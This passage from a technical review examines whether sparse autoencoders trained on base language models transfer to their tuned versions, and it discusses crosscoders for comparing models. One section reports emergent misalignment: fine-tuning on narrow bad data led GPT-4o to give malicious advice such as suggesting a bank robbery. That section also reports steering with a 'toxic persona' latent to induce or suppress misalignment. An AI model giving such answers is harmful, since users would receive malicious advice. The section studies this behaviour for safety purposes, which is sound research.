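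The experimenters attribute the failure to Gemma v1 2B's weights, which differ much more between the base and tuned versions than those of other fine-tuned models. This is plausible, but the evidence is a comparison across models and doesn't identify which part of the change breaks the SAE. One failure in three model pairs also gives little idea of how common such failures are.

Another group tried existing SAEs on models fine-tuned for narrower tasks. An SAE from base Mistral worked reasonably well at layer 8 of a version trained on mathematics, but an SAE from base Gemma v1 2B performed badly at layer 6 of a version trained on Python code. The activations of the two Gemma models had an average cosine similarity of 0.66, while those of the two Mistral models were mostly close to 1. The group suggests this comparison as a first check before reusing an SAE, since it takes little compute. However,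 the Python version was made from the tuned Gemma model, so the SAE's failure on it partly repeats the earlier failure on the tuned model.

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) found evidence that post-training did not replace Gemma's concepts, though these results might suggest it did. They took SAEs with 16,384 latents from layer 12 of the base and tuned models and ran both models on the same text. For each latent in one SAE, they found the latent in the other whose activation strength correlated with it most closely. They discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or padding, pairs whose top tokens had no keyword in common, and cases in which several latents shared one partner. About half remained.

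Lan and colleagues then compared the directions of the matched latents with singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). This method reduces each set of vectors to its main dimensions, then finds linear combinations of those dimensions that correlate across the two sets. A perfect match scores 1. The Gemma pair scored 0.84, while random pairings of the same latents scored 0.008.

An SAE can fail to transfer even when the SVCCA score is high, because a change of coordinates doesn't affect the score. Suppose a base model represents "French" as (1, 0) and "plural" as (0, 1), and post-training rotates every vector by 90 degrees. "French" becomes (0, 1) and "plural" becomes (−1, 0). The SVCCA score is still perfect, but the base SAE now identifies French words as plural. Neither latent activates on plural words, because a latent's activation cannot be negative.

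Adding the same vector to every activation would also break the SAE without changing any concept direction, and it could activate many latents at once. The thousands of active latents in the Gemma swap look more like the result of such a shift than of a few new concepts, but the experimenters did not test for a shift. If a shift is the cause, fitting a simple linear map from the tuned model's activations to the base model's should restore much of the SAE's performance.

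The evidence for preserved geometry is also limited. A second measure, representational similarity analysis, tests whether latents that are close together in one dictionary are also close in the other. It gave only 0.25, though random pairings scored 0.0004. Both scores also exclude the half of the latents that had no plausible partner. That half could include features that post-training removed or created, as well as latents that differ only because Lan and colleagues compared two separately trained SAEs.

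The share of matched latents is a poor predictor of how well SAEs transfer. For the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, Lan and colleagues kept between 16.4 and 33.5 percent of pairs, depending on the layers compared. This is a smaller share than for Gemma v1 2B, even though base SAEs work well in tuned Gemma 2 9B.

### Repair by further training

In the 2024 experiments, training the Mistral base SAE a little further, on 5 million tokens of activations from the tuned model, fixed the outlier problem. The activations again came from Pile text, but this time they included the outliers. The table compares the resulting SAE with the unchanged base SAE and with an SAE trained from scratch on the tuned model, all with outliers counted.

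| SAE run in tuned Mistral | Active latents ($L_0$) | Increase in loss | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base SAE, unchanged | 170 | 0.14 | 32.2% |
| Base SAE, trained further | 86 | 0.11 | 65.4% |
| Native SAE | 101 | 0.08 | 69.4% |

The repaired SAE comes close to the native one with fewer active latents. For Qwen, with the same number of active latents, 2.5 million tokens were enough to raise variance explained from −160.2 to 74.2 percent, compared with 76.2 percent for the native SAE. The repaired SAE increased loss by 0.39, slightly less than the native SAE's 0.43.

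The original SAEs needed 800 million tokens, so the Mistral repair used 160 times less data. But it still took about 20,000 training updates, a tenth of the original number, because the experimenters updated the SAE after every 256 activations instead of every 4,096. The latents therefore had more opportunity to change than the token count suggests.

The experimenters did not check whether the repaired latents were as interpretable as those of a native SAE. A researcher who has already described what the base latents respond to can't assume that those descriptions still apply after the repair. The repair also used no conversations, so it did not address features that appear only in chat. The experimenters did not try it on Gemma v1 2B, the pair that needed it most.

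### How public SAE suites handle tuned models

Developers would like SAEs to transfer from base to tuned models because SAEs can take a lot of computing power to train. The main release of the Gemma Scope suite contains more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, and producing it took over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Besides the SAEs for base models, Lieberum and colleagues trained a few for the tuned 9B model, at three of its 42 layers, for comparison.

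As a compromise, the team trained the tuned model's SAEs on the same pretraining documents as the base SAEs, but put the template's opening for a user's turn before each document and its opening for the model's turn after it. They skipped the activations on the user opening, citing the very large norms reported in the 2024 experiment.

To test transfer, Lieberum and colleagues had the tuned 9B model write 1,024 replies to prompts from the data used to fine-tune Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. They then inserted base SAEs and native SAEs at the reply tokens. Both raised the loss only a little, the base SAEs slightly more, but the gap in FVU was wider. The Mistral results showed the same pattern on Pile text. The team had no native SAEs for tuned Gemma 2 2B, but the base SAEs reconstructed its activations on user prompts well. The transfer failure seen with Gemma v1 2B therefore did not recur in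 Gemma 2.

Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly "re-weights" features the base model already had. It also adds some chat-specific features, which have little influence on next-token prediction. When a base SAE misses these new features, FVU rises in proportion to their size in the activations, but the loss rises only to the extent that later layers use them.

For example, if new features carry 8 percent of the variance in the tuned model, and the base SAE misses all of them but is otherwise as good as the native one, its FVU is 0.08 higher. If the missing features matter for only one token in a hundred, and the loss on that token rises by 1, the average loss rises by 0.01. The hypothesis could therefore still hold even if new features matter a lot for a few tokens, such as the first word of a refusal.

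The comparison may make base SAEs look better than they are. The native SAEs were trained on web documents in a chat wrapper, with no replies, so they could lack many of the same chat-specific features as the base SAEs. An SAE trained on real replies would be harder to match.

The Gemma Scope team also tested whether a change in activation scale could explain the wider gap in FVU. They rescaled the tuned model's activations to match the average length of the base model's before passing them to the base SAE. Fewer latents became active, but the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy got very slightly worse, so a uniform change in length does not explain the gap.

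For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues made further training of base SAEs their standard method. Gemma Scope 2 covers five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For each tuned model, they copy the corresponding base SAEs and train the copies on replies that the tuned model wrote, which provides the conversational data that the earlier SAEs lacked. They justify starting from a copy by citing earlier results that moving an SAE to the tuned model typically doesn't require resetting many of its latents. They also say that starting this way speeds up training and makes the base and tuned SAEs directly comparable.

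Initializing the tuned SAE with a copy of the base SAE's weights also biases the comparison towards similarity. If a latent's directions in the two SAEs have a cosine similarity of 0.95, the model's own feature may have barely changed. Or several directions may have been able to reconstruct the activations about equally well, and training stayed near the one it started from.

A useful control would be to train a second copy of the base SAE on the base model's activations as it processes the same replies. Its latents would move only because of the new text and extra training, so any additional movement in the tuned model's SAE would be better evidence of a change in the model.

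### Dream-7B and the deepest layers

The 2024 experiment used only middle layers, and the Gemma Scope SAEs for the tuned 9B model stop at layer 31 of 42. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer over a wider range of depths in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which starts from a sequence of masked positions and fills them in over repeated steps. Unlike an ordinary language model, it can use words on both sides of a gap.

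Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with about 16,000 latents on the base and tuned versions of Dream-7B, at layers 1, 5, 10, 14, 23 and 27. They trained the SAEs for both versions on text from the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed documents. For the transfer test, they used SAEs trained on activations at masked positions. They inserted both SAEs into the tuned model and measured variance explained, the change in the model's loss on masked tokens, and the change in loss on short replies that the tuned model had generated.

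At layers 1 to 23, the base SAE and the native SAE gave nearly identical results. At layer 27, the base SAE increased the loss more than the native SAE did, and the difference was large on the tuned model's replies. Wang and colleagues conclude that the deepest layer uses directions important for following instructions, which the base dictionary does not capture.

This finding conflicts with the idea that new features have little effect on prediction, at least if that idea is meant to apply at every depth. Both results could hold if new features in a middle layer matter only for a few tokens, while a layer close to the output must directly reflect that the tuned model now gives different answers. In that case, base SAEs would be better for studying how a tuned model represents its input, and native SAEs would be better for studying how it produces its reply.

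The agreement at the other layers is weaker evidence than it looks. Wang and colleagues trained each SAE on 150 million tokens, whereas every Gemma Scope SAE was trained on at least 4 billion. With so little training, two SAEs may perform alike because both miss the finer features. Also, inserting an SAE at an early layer of Dream-7B can lower the model's loss, so a similar change in loss there doesn't show that both SAEs reconstruct the activations accurately.

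The failure at layer 27 is harder to dismiss, because the native SAE had the same size and training and did much better on the replies. But the result comes from one diffusion model, and no layers between 23 and 27 were tested, so it isn't clear whether the change is gradual or sudden. Researchers could look for the same failure in ordinary language models with Gemma Scope 2, which provides SAEs for every layer of the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3.

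## Existing features active in new contexts

Galichin and colleagues argue that a base model's SAE works in the tuned model because of feature drift, in which the tuned model uses the same features on different inputs or at different strengths. Another possible explanation is that post-training barely changed the activations.

They tested base SAEs on six matched pairs of base and instruction-tuned models: Gemma 2 at 2 and 9 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 at 3 and 7 billion. For each base model, they trained SAEs at three layers, about 35, 55 and 75 percent of the way through the network. Each SAE had 65,536 latents, kept the 100 strongest on each token and was trained on 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a public pretraining collection. The chat text came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a 2023 collection of real conversations between people and language models. The six pairs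 date from 2024, so the replies that the tuned models processed had been written by other models.

Switching the base model from pretraining text to chat text raised FVU by about 5 percentage points. Switching from the base to the tuned model on the same chat text added another 2 to 3 points. The change of text raised FVU about twice as much as the change of weights, which agrees with the earlier results on Mistral.

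The experimenters also trained SAEs on the tuned models themselves, using chat text. These native SAEs left about 9 percentage points less variance unexplained than the transferred SAEs, despite training on only 0.5 billion tokens. If a native SAE leaves 15 percent of the variance unexplained, for example, the transferred one leaves 24 percent, which is 60 percent more. The transferred SAEs had lost only 7 to 8 points in the transfer, so by these rough averages the native SAEs did slightly better on chat activations than the base SAEs did on their own training text. The base SAEs evidently lack something that helps describe a tuned model in conversation. Post-training may have created it, or the base model may also have it but rarely use it on web text. Training an SAE on the base model with chat text would distinguish these possibilities, but the experiment did not include this.

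The two Qwen2.5 pairs were an exception, because their base SAEs lost very little in either step. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data, which would make the base and tuned versions more alike. That could explain why switching models had little effect. It is less clear why it would also limit the loss when switching from web text to chat text, since the Qwen SAEs, like the others, were trained only on SlimPajama. Perhaps a base model trained on many conversations represents them with much the same features as ordinary prose, but the experiment did not test this.

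### The explained ratio and the intersection ratio

To see whether similar activations could explain the transfer, Galichin and colleagues ran both models in each pair on the same 10 million tokens of SlimPajama and kept only the tokens where the cosine similarity between the two activations was below 0.9. In the median model, these made up 13.0 percent of tokens at the early layer, 17.1 percent at the middle layer and 12.7 percent at the late layer.

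On these tokens they computed two ratios. The explained ratio compares the base SAE's error on the tuned model's activation with the distance between the two models' activations:

$$ER=\frac{\mathrm{MSE}(x_{tuned},\,\hat{x}_{tuned})}{\mathrm{MSE}(x_{tuned},\,x_{base})}$$

Here MSE is the mean squared error and $\hat{x}_{tuned}$ is the base SAE's reconstruction. A value below 1 means that the reconstruction is closer to the tuned activation than the base activation is. The intersection ratio compares the sets of latents that are active in the two models, $f_{base}$ and $f_{tuned}$:

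$$IR=\frac{|f_{base}\cap f_{tuned}|}{|f_{base}\cup f_{tuned}|}$$

It is 1 if the same latents are active in both models and 0 if they have none in common.

The toy dictionary from earlier has the entries (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). If the base model's activation on some token is (2, 2, 1) and the tuned model's is (0, 2, 1), their cosine is 0.75, so the token passes the filter, and the squared distance between them is 4. The base SAE reconstructs the tuned activation as (0, 1.2, 1.6), with a squared error of 1, so the explained ratio is 0.25. Both latents are active in the base model but only the second is active in the tuned model, so the intersection ratio is 0.5.

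Across the six pairs and three depths, the explained ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and the intersection ratio from 0.1 to 0.5. Each SAE keeps 100 latents per token, so the two models shared about 18 of them at an intersection ratio of 0.1 and about 67 at 0.5. Galichin and colleagues conclude that the base SAE captures patterns specific to the tuned model and uses different latents to do so.

An explained ratio below 1 is easy to achieve on these tokens. If two vectors of equal length have a cosine of 0.9, the squared distance between them is 20 percent of their squared length. An SAE whose squared error stays below that level will have a ratio below 1 on every such pair that passes the filter. A ratio below 1 also doesn't rule out new directions. At a ratio of 0.5, the SAE's squared error is half the squared difference between the models. That error could be ordinary imprecision or a new direction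 that accounts for half of the change and is missing from the base dictionary.

Galichin and colleagues report no noise baseline for the intersection ratio, which can fall sharply even when the activation hardly changes. Suppose an SAE keeps the two strongest latents, and on some token three candidates have strengths of 5.00, 1.01 and 1.00. Raising the last by 0.02 replaces the second latent with the third, and the ratio drops to one third. Two random sets of 100 latents out of 65,536 would usually share none, so the models share far more than chance would produce. A more useful comparison would be the overlap that remains after adding random noise as large as the difference between the two models. Galichin and colleagues also computed the ratio only on tokens where the activations diverge, so it probably understates the overlap on ordinary tokens.

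They acknowledge that low overlap could mean the SAE represents the tuned activations badly. They rule this out because losses in the reconstruction test were small, but that test averaged over all tokens of chat text, while the ratios describe a selected minority of tokens in web text.

A fixed dictionary can also make new directions look like drift. If post-training creates a direction halfway between two old ones, the base SAE reconstructs it perfectly by activating both old latents together, so the new concept appears as an unusual combination of existing features. Whether the direction counts as new depends on whether the model uses it as a single unit, which cannot be determined from reconstruction.

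The six-pair test is good evidence that directions from the base model can describe most of the tuned model's activity. It is much weaker evidence that post-training adds no new directions, and the native SAEs' better scores suggest that the base dictionaries miss something. Experiments that start from a particular trained behaviour, such as Galichin and colleagues' own study of refusal, can test the idea more directly.

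### Misaligned-persona features

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it behave badly in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a team at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code or on incorrect advice in a single field, with about 6,000 examples in each dataset. The resulting models gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. A model trained on bad advice about car maintenance, for example, suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

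To find the cause, the team took an SAE trained on GPT-4o's pretraining data and ran it on the post-trained model before and after the harmful fine-tuning. They measured the average activation of each of the SAE's 2.1 million latents on 44 prompts and kept the 1,000 that had increased most. They then steered the model with each latent by adding its decoder vector to the activations at every token. Ten latents controlled misalignment most strongly when the team limited incoherent answers to 10 percent.

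The most effective was latent 10, labeled "toxic persona". In pretraining documents, it is most active on speech by morally dubious characters, and in chats it is active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Several of the other nine latents respond to sarcasm. Adding latent 10's vector made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in latent 10's activation after fine-tuning separated every misaligned model in the set from every aligned one. Its activation rose when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared at 25 percent bad data for health advice and 75 percent for code.

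The team's explanation is that pretraining teaches a model many characters, some of them malicious. Strengthening a malicious character makes the bad training answers more probable, but it also affects answers on every other subject. Some further support comes from reinforcement learning, where the reasoning model o3-mini also became broadly misaligned when the team rewarded it for bad answers. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so it is more likely to strengthen a pattern the model already has than to build a new one.

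Given the SAE's origin, the persona features probably predate post-training. However, the team compared two post-trained models, so they explained the change caused by harmful fine-tuning, not the step from base model to assistant. They also searched only directions in the pretraining dictionary, so they could show that an existing feature was sufficient to cause misalignment but could not find a new one that contributed alongside it.

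The persona result has held up in other model families. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) worked with the tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers, and separately on good answers from the same field. Comparing the two fine-tuned versions cancels out changes that come only from the subject matter. The harmful data produced misaligned responses 17 to 35 percent of the time. Steering Gemma 3 27B with a single latent that responds to requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant made 62 percent of its responses misaligned, more than any of the harmful datasets did.

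Most latents that changed had no such effect. Vetter and colleagues classified the 200 latents with the largest increases and the 200 with the largest decreases, and most had no apparent connection to alignment. They chose about 30 candidates per model by reading descriptions of what each latent responds to, and a fifth of these induced misalignment. As a control, they drew 50 latents at random from the same pools. In the three models for which they give averages, the random latents produced misaligned answers at best 0.06 to 0.20 percent of the time, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 percent for the chosen ones. The size of a latent's shift did not predict its effect in steering. A list of the latents that shifted most is therefore only a starting point for explaining a change in behaviour.

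Vetter and colleagues also looked for the source of these features by ranking a million web documents by how strongly they activated the causal latents. The top documents were often stories about villains and domination, which is consistent with the features originating in pretraining. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same content did. The form of the training text apparently mattered, as well as whether it activated the features. Because these experiments began with tuned models, they show that the features existed before the harmful fine-tuning but leave open whether they existed before instruction tuning.

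### A backtracking direction in Llama 3.1 8B

Comparing a base model with a model trained from it gives clearer evidence about what existed before that training. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) made this comparison to study backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning to try another. Backtracking is common in reasoning models, which write out many steps before they answer. The researchers compared the base model Llama 3.1 8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by training that base model on reasoning text from a larger model.

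They had the reasoning model write solutions to 300 prompts and asked GPT-4o to mark the sentences in which the reasoning model backtracked. They then ran both models over these solutions. In each model, they averaged the layer 10 activations from 13 to 8 tokens before a backtracking sentence, a span that usually covered the start of the previous sentence. Subtracting the average over all the sampled text gave one backtracking direction per model.

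The two directions had a cosine of about 0.74, far above what random directions would give in 4,096 dimensions, though only about 55 percent of one direction's squared length lies along the other. Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model's activations made the reasoning model backtrack about as much as adding its own direction did. Neither direction made the base model backtrack.

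Ward and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. The base model's direction doesn't directly raise the probability of words such as "wait". Adding it also had a much larger effect than adding the average activation, amplifying the existing activation, or adding directions for other kinds of reasoning step. But random noise increased the use of "wait" somewhat, which suggests that the reasoning model starts to backtrack fairly easily.

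The size of the effect is uncertain because the experimenters measured backtracking by counting the words "wait" and "hmm". GPT-4o classified 63 percent of the sentences flagged by this keyword check as backtracking without steering, and 48 percent at the strongest setting in that comparison. When the experimenters read flagged sentences themselves, the figure was about 83 percent. Part of the measured increase may still be extra uses of "wait" with no real change of approach. The direction is also present through much of the text, including passages without backtracking, and backtracking sometimes occurs without it. Ward and colleagues therefore suspect that it is one of several signals that work together.

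The experimenters found similar directions at the same positions in the same text, and the models differed mainly in what their later layers did with them, so feature drift doesn't describe this result very well. The base model may have the direction because anticipating a change of approach helps it predict the next words of somebody else's argument. Further training then connected that information to the model's own decisions about what to write. A base SAE could represent such a direction accurately in both models, but steering experiments on the base model would wrongly suggest that the direction had nothing to do with backtracking.

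### Steering base models to reason

Ward's result raises the question of how much of a reasoning model's ability one can get by adding vectors to its base model. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this on nine matched pairs of base and reasoning models in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They built hybrids in which the base model writes the answer and the reasoning model only influences when and how the base model is steered.

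They first trained an SAE on each reasoning model, using activations averaged over each sentence of its reasoning. The SAEs they selected had only 5 to 15 latents, so each latent acted as a broad category of reasoning step. For each category, they then optimised a vector to make the base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's next token where the two models disagreed. A small network set the vector's strength.

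During a test, both models process the text as the base model generates it. When their next tokens would differ, the small SAE identifies a category from the reasoning model's activations, and the program adds the corresponding vector to the base model. Otherwise, the base model continues unchanged. The hybrid's score is the share of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models that it closes.

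Three of the nine reasoning models came from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, so they give the fairest comparison. Open-Reasoner-Zero was trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for its own answers. R1-Distill was trained to imitate reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1, and QwQ had both kinds of training. The table gives their results on MATH500, a set of math problems.

| Reasoning model | Base accuracy | Hybrid accuracy | Reasoning model's accuracy | Gap closed | Tokens steered |
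|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% | 12.2% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% | 23.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% | 22.7% |

The Open-Reasoner-Zero hybrid gained 20.7 of a possible 34.7 points. The other two hybrids gained less than 6, even though the program steered them almost twice as often.

Over three sets of mathematics problems, the four pairs trained by reinforcement learning closed an average of 76 percent of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues give 11 percent for imitation, which matches their detailed results only if QwQ counts as imitation-trained. The four purely imitation-trained pairs averaged about 8 percent. Results also varied widely among the models trained by reinforcement learning. On the two harder problem sets, the 7B and 32B models closed only about half of the gap, while the 0.5B model closed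 nearly all of a much smaller gap.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, whereas imitation teaches it new ones. Control experiments on two of the reinforcement-learning pairs support the claim about reinforcement learning. The full method closed about 77 percent of the gap in both pairs. Choosing the category at random reduced this to between 20 and 28 percent, and using random vectors made the hybrids worse than the base models. Steering at random positions removed the benefit for the 1.5B model but still closed 28 percent of the gap for the 32B model.

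The reasoning model contributes to every hybrid answer, so the results don't show that a base model could reach these scores alone. Each of its choices among 15 categories supplies at most about 4 bits, and the timing and strength of the steering add some more, but together these are too little to specify a whole solution. The vectors show that the base model can produce these reasoning steps when steered with them. However, they were found by optimisation, so the base model may never use those directions on its own.

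The claim about imitation is less secure. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may have failed to find good vectors for the models trained purely by imitation. All four of these models also learned from the same teacher, so the difference could partly reflect that teacher's style of reasoning.

For the Llama pair that Ward and colleagues studied, which is one of these four, the hybrid did barely better than the base model on one problem set and slightly worse on the other two. This can be consistent with their finding that the reasoning model uses a direction from the base model. Imitation training may have changed how later layers respond to that direction, in which case steering the base model wouldn't reproduce the new behaviour. An existing representation can therefore contribute to a new ability that the base model lacks.

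### Narrow fine-tuning as a stand-in for instruction tuning

Instruction tuning covers thousands of kinds of request, whereas the persona and reasoning experiments each concern a more limited change. The persona team note that their fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so they expected the representations to stay similar and an ordinary SAE to work. They add that longer and broader training might require other tools, such as crosscoders.

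Another group tried a similar search on the full step from base to chat model in Gemma 2 2B. They looked for latents in a base SAE that were more active in the chat model, but those they found were not interpretable. They suggest that template tokens may have distorted the activations, that the two models may differ too much, or that the SAE may have been too small or poorly trained. They also did not test each latent's effect by steering. Galichin and colleagues had more success with base latents in the same model, but they already knew they were looking for refusal.

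Part of the difference may come from how narrow training changes a model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Twenty had learned false facts, six showed emergent misalignment, six played a game with a forbidden word, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers. The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. They then used these averages to find words related to the fine-tuning and to steer the fine-tuned model.

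Even on unrelated text, the average differences revealed the subject of the training. For instance, a model trained on false claims about baking produced text about cakes when the researchers steered it with its average difference. The researchers gave these results to an AI agent that could also ask the models five questions. The agent identified the general purpose of the training for 91 percent of the 33 models. The best agent without the results did so for 39 percent, even with 50 questions.

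Chat tuning left little or no trace of this kind. In a further test on models trained on false facts, the researchers compared the narrowly fine-tuned chat model with the original base model, which meant the difference also included all of the chat tuning. The agent did about as well as before, so the small final round of narrow training dominated the average difference.

Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes these traces. If every training example concerns baking, a model can reduce its loss by shifting all its activations slightly towards baking. Removing the shift made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting their own training data. It also made the Qwen and Llama models tested better at predicting ordinary text, but not Gemma 3 1B. Adding pretraining text to the fine-tuning data weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agents could no longer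 reliably identify the purpose of the training, but the models also learned the false facts less well, especially the Llama model.

A method that ranks latents by their average increase, as the persona team's did, easily finds a constant shift. Suppose narrow training raises one latent by 0.5 on every prompt, while instruction tuning raises another by 5 on the 2 percent of prompts that call for a refusal. The average increases are 0.5 and 0.1, so the second latent would rank much lower, even though its increase on the refusal prompts is ten times larger than the first's. Narrow fine-tuning can show that an existing feature is able to drive a behaviour, but it is poor evidence of how easy such features will be to find after instruction tuning, or of how much of the change they explain.

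Narrow training can also change the strengths of an SAE's latents much more than it changes the raw activations. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on logical inference, school mathematics, refusal of harmful requests and tool use, with 2,000 examples for each task except tool use, which had 50. At layers 7, 13 and 22, the average cosine between activations before and after training was at least 0.96. The cosine between latent strengths before and after training was much lower, particularly at layer 22, where it fell to 0.71 for mathematics and refusal and to 0.56 for logical inference.

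These numbers are compatible because a large component shared by all activations can hide a change in the rest. For example, (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99, but if an SAE stores the shared (10, 0, 0) in its bias, the remaining parts have a cosine of 0. The change in the latents may therefore be real, but some latents may have switched on or off because they were close to their thresholds, and Chopra doesn't compare the change with the effect of random noise. The same uncertainty applies to the low intersection ratios in the six-pair test.

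Chopra started with the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B, so his results describe what a second, narrow round of training does to an assistant. He also reports that safety training, unlike the other tasks, disrupts more features in early layers than in late ones, with 30 at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But his method retrieves ten features for each unusual direction of change, so these totals represent only three directions that crossed his threshold at layer 7 and one at layer 22. These are too few to show where safety training acts, even in this one model.

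## Shared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and its chat version

A base model's SAE is limited to the base model's directions. Training a second SAE on the tuned model and picking out the latents with no counterpart in the first is an unreliable way to find new directions, because many latents lack a counterpart even when both SAEs come from the same model.

### Seed variation between SAEs

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that set the starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, once for encoder vectors and once for decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at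 least 0.7. In Pythia 160M, two SAEs with 32,768 latents shared 42 percent of them. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared 30 percent.

A 30 percent overlap between separate SAEs for base and tuned Llama 3 8B would therefore be no evidence that post-training had changed anything. Reading the unmatched latents would not help much either, because Paulo and Belrose found that many of them have a clear meaning. Training for longer increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty on the total strength of the active latents also overlapped more than TopK SAEs did. Both headline figures come from feedforward layers. In GPT-2 and SmolLM, two other small models, the overlap was lower still in the residual stream.

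*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), a large comparison of seeds, models and SAE types, gives a partial explanation. It reports that the latents that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others have little effect individually, but together they occupy low-dimensional subspaces that do recur. For example, one SAE might represent a three-dimensional subspace with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another with (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, −⅓, ⅔). The two sets span the same subspace, but no direction in one has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so none would count as shared.

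One way around the problem is to start the second SAE from the first, as the Gemma Scope 2 team did and as Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues did in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. Another is to train a single dictionary on both models at once.

### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder at Anthropic. To compare two models, the researcher runs both on the same text and takes their activations, $h^{base}$ and $h^{tuned}$, at the same layer and token. The crosscoder computes one list of strengths from the pair:

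$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{base}h^{base}+W_{enc}^{tuned}h^{tuned}+b_{enc}\right)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each latent $j$ has one strength $f_j$ but two decoder vectors, which reconstruct the two activations:

$$\hat h^{base}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{base}+b^{base},\qquad \hat h^{tuned}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{tuned}+b^{tuned}$$

Training minimises the two squared errors plus an L1 penalty:

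$$\|h^{base}-\hat h^{base}\|^2+\|h^{tuned}-\hat h^{tuned}\|^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j\left(\|d_j^{base}\|+\|d_j^{tuned}\|\right)$$

If a latent doesn't help to reconstruct the base model's activations, its base vector adds to the penalty without reducing the error, and training shrinks it towards zero. This is more likely because the penalty adds the lengths of the base and tuned vectors. If the tuned vector has length 1 and the base vector has length 0.1, removing the base vector lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1. An ordinary SAE trained on the two activations joined end to end would penalise the length of the joined vector, $\sqrt{1^2+0.1^2}$, and removing the base part would lower that by only 0.005.

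A researcher can then look for latents that belong to one model by comparing the lengths of the two vectors:

$$\Delta_{norm}=\frac12\left(\frac{\|d_j^{tuned}\|-\|d_j^{base}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{tuned}\|,\|d_j^{base}\|)}+1\right)$$

The score is 0.5 if the vectors are equally long, 1 if the base vector is zero and 0 if the tuned vector is zero. Lindsey and colleagues applied a similar test to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, using a crosscoder with one million latents. The latents fell into three clear groups: a large group shared by both models, and a group of 4,000 to 5,000 specific to each model. Most of the model-specific latents had no immediately clear meaning, and Lindsey and colleagues presented the results as preliminary.

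### How the L1 penalty creates false differences

Minder and colleagues collected activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B and its tuned version on a mixture of web text and conversations. They then trained a crosscoder with 73,728 latents, about 100 of them active per token. They called a latent "chat-only" if its $\Delta_{norm}$ was at least 0.9, meaning its base vector is at most a fifth as long as its tuned one. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 such latents. They identified two ways the loss could produce these latents even when the base model represents the same concept.

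They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has the same direction in both models, with strength 2 in the base model and 5 in the tuned model, and let $\lambda$ be 4. A base vector long enough to reproduce the full strength of 2 gives no error but a penalty of 8. At half that length, the error is 1 and the penalty is 4, for a total of 5. With no base vector, the error is 4 and the penalty is zero, which is the lowest possible total. In the tuned model, leaving the concept out would give a total of 25. The lowest total there is 16, which comes from reproducing a strength of 3, with an error of 4 and a penalty of 12. The latent's $\Delta_{norm}$ is therefore 1, although the true strengths would give 0.8.

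The second is latent decoupling, in which one concept is split between two latents. Suppose a concept has the same direction in both models and a strength of 3 whenever it is active. It is active in both models on token A, only in the tuned model on token B, and only in the base model on token C. The clearest description uses three latents, one for each case. If all the vectors have length 1, the penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$ is 6 on token A and 3 each on tokens B and C, or 12 in total.

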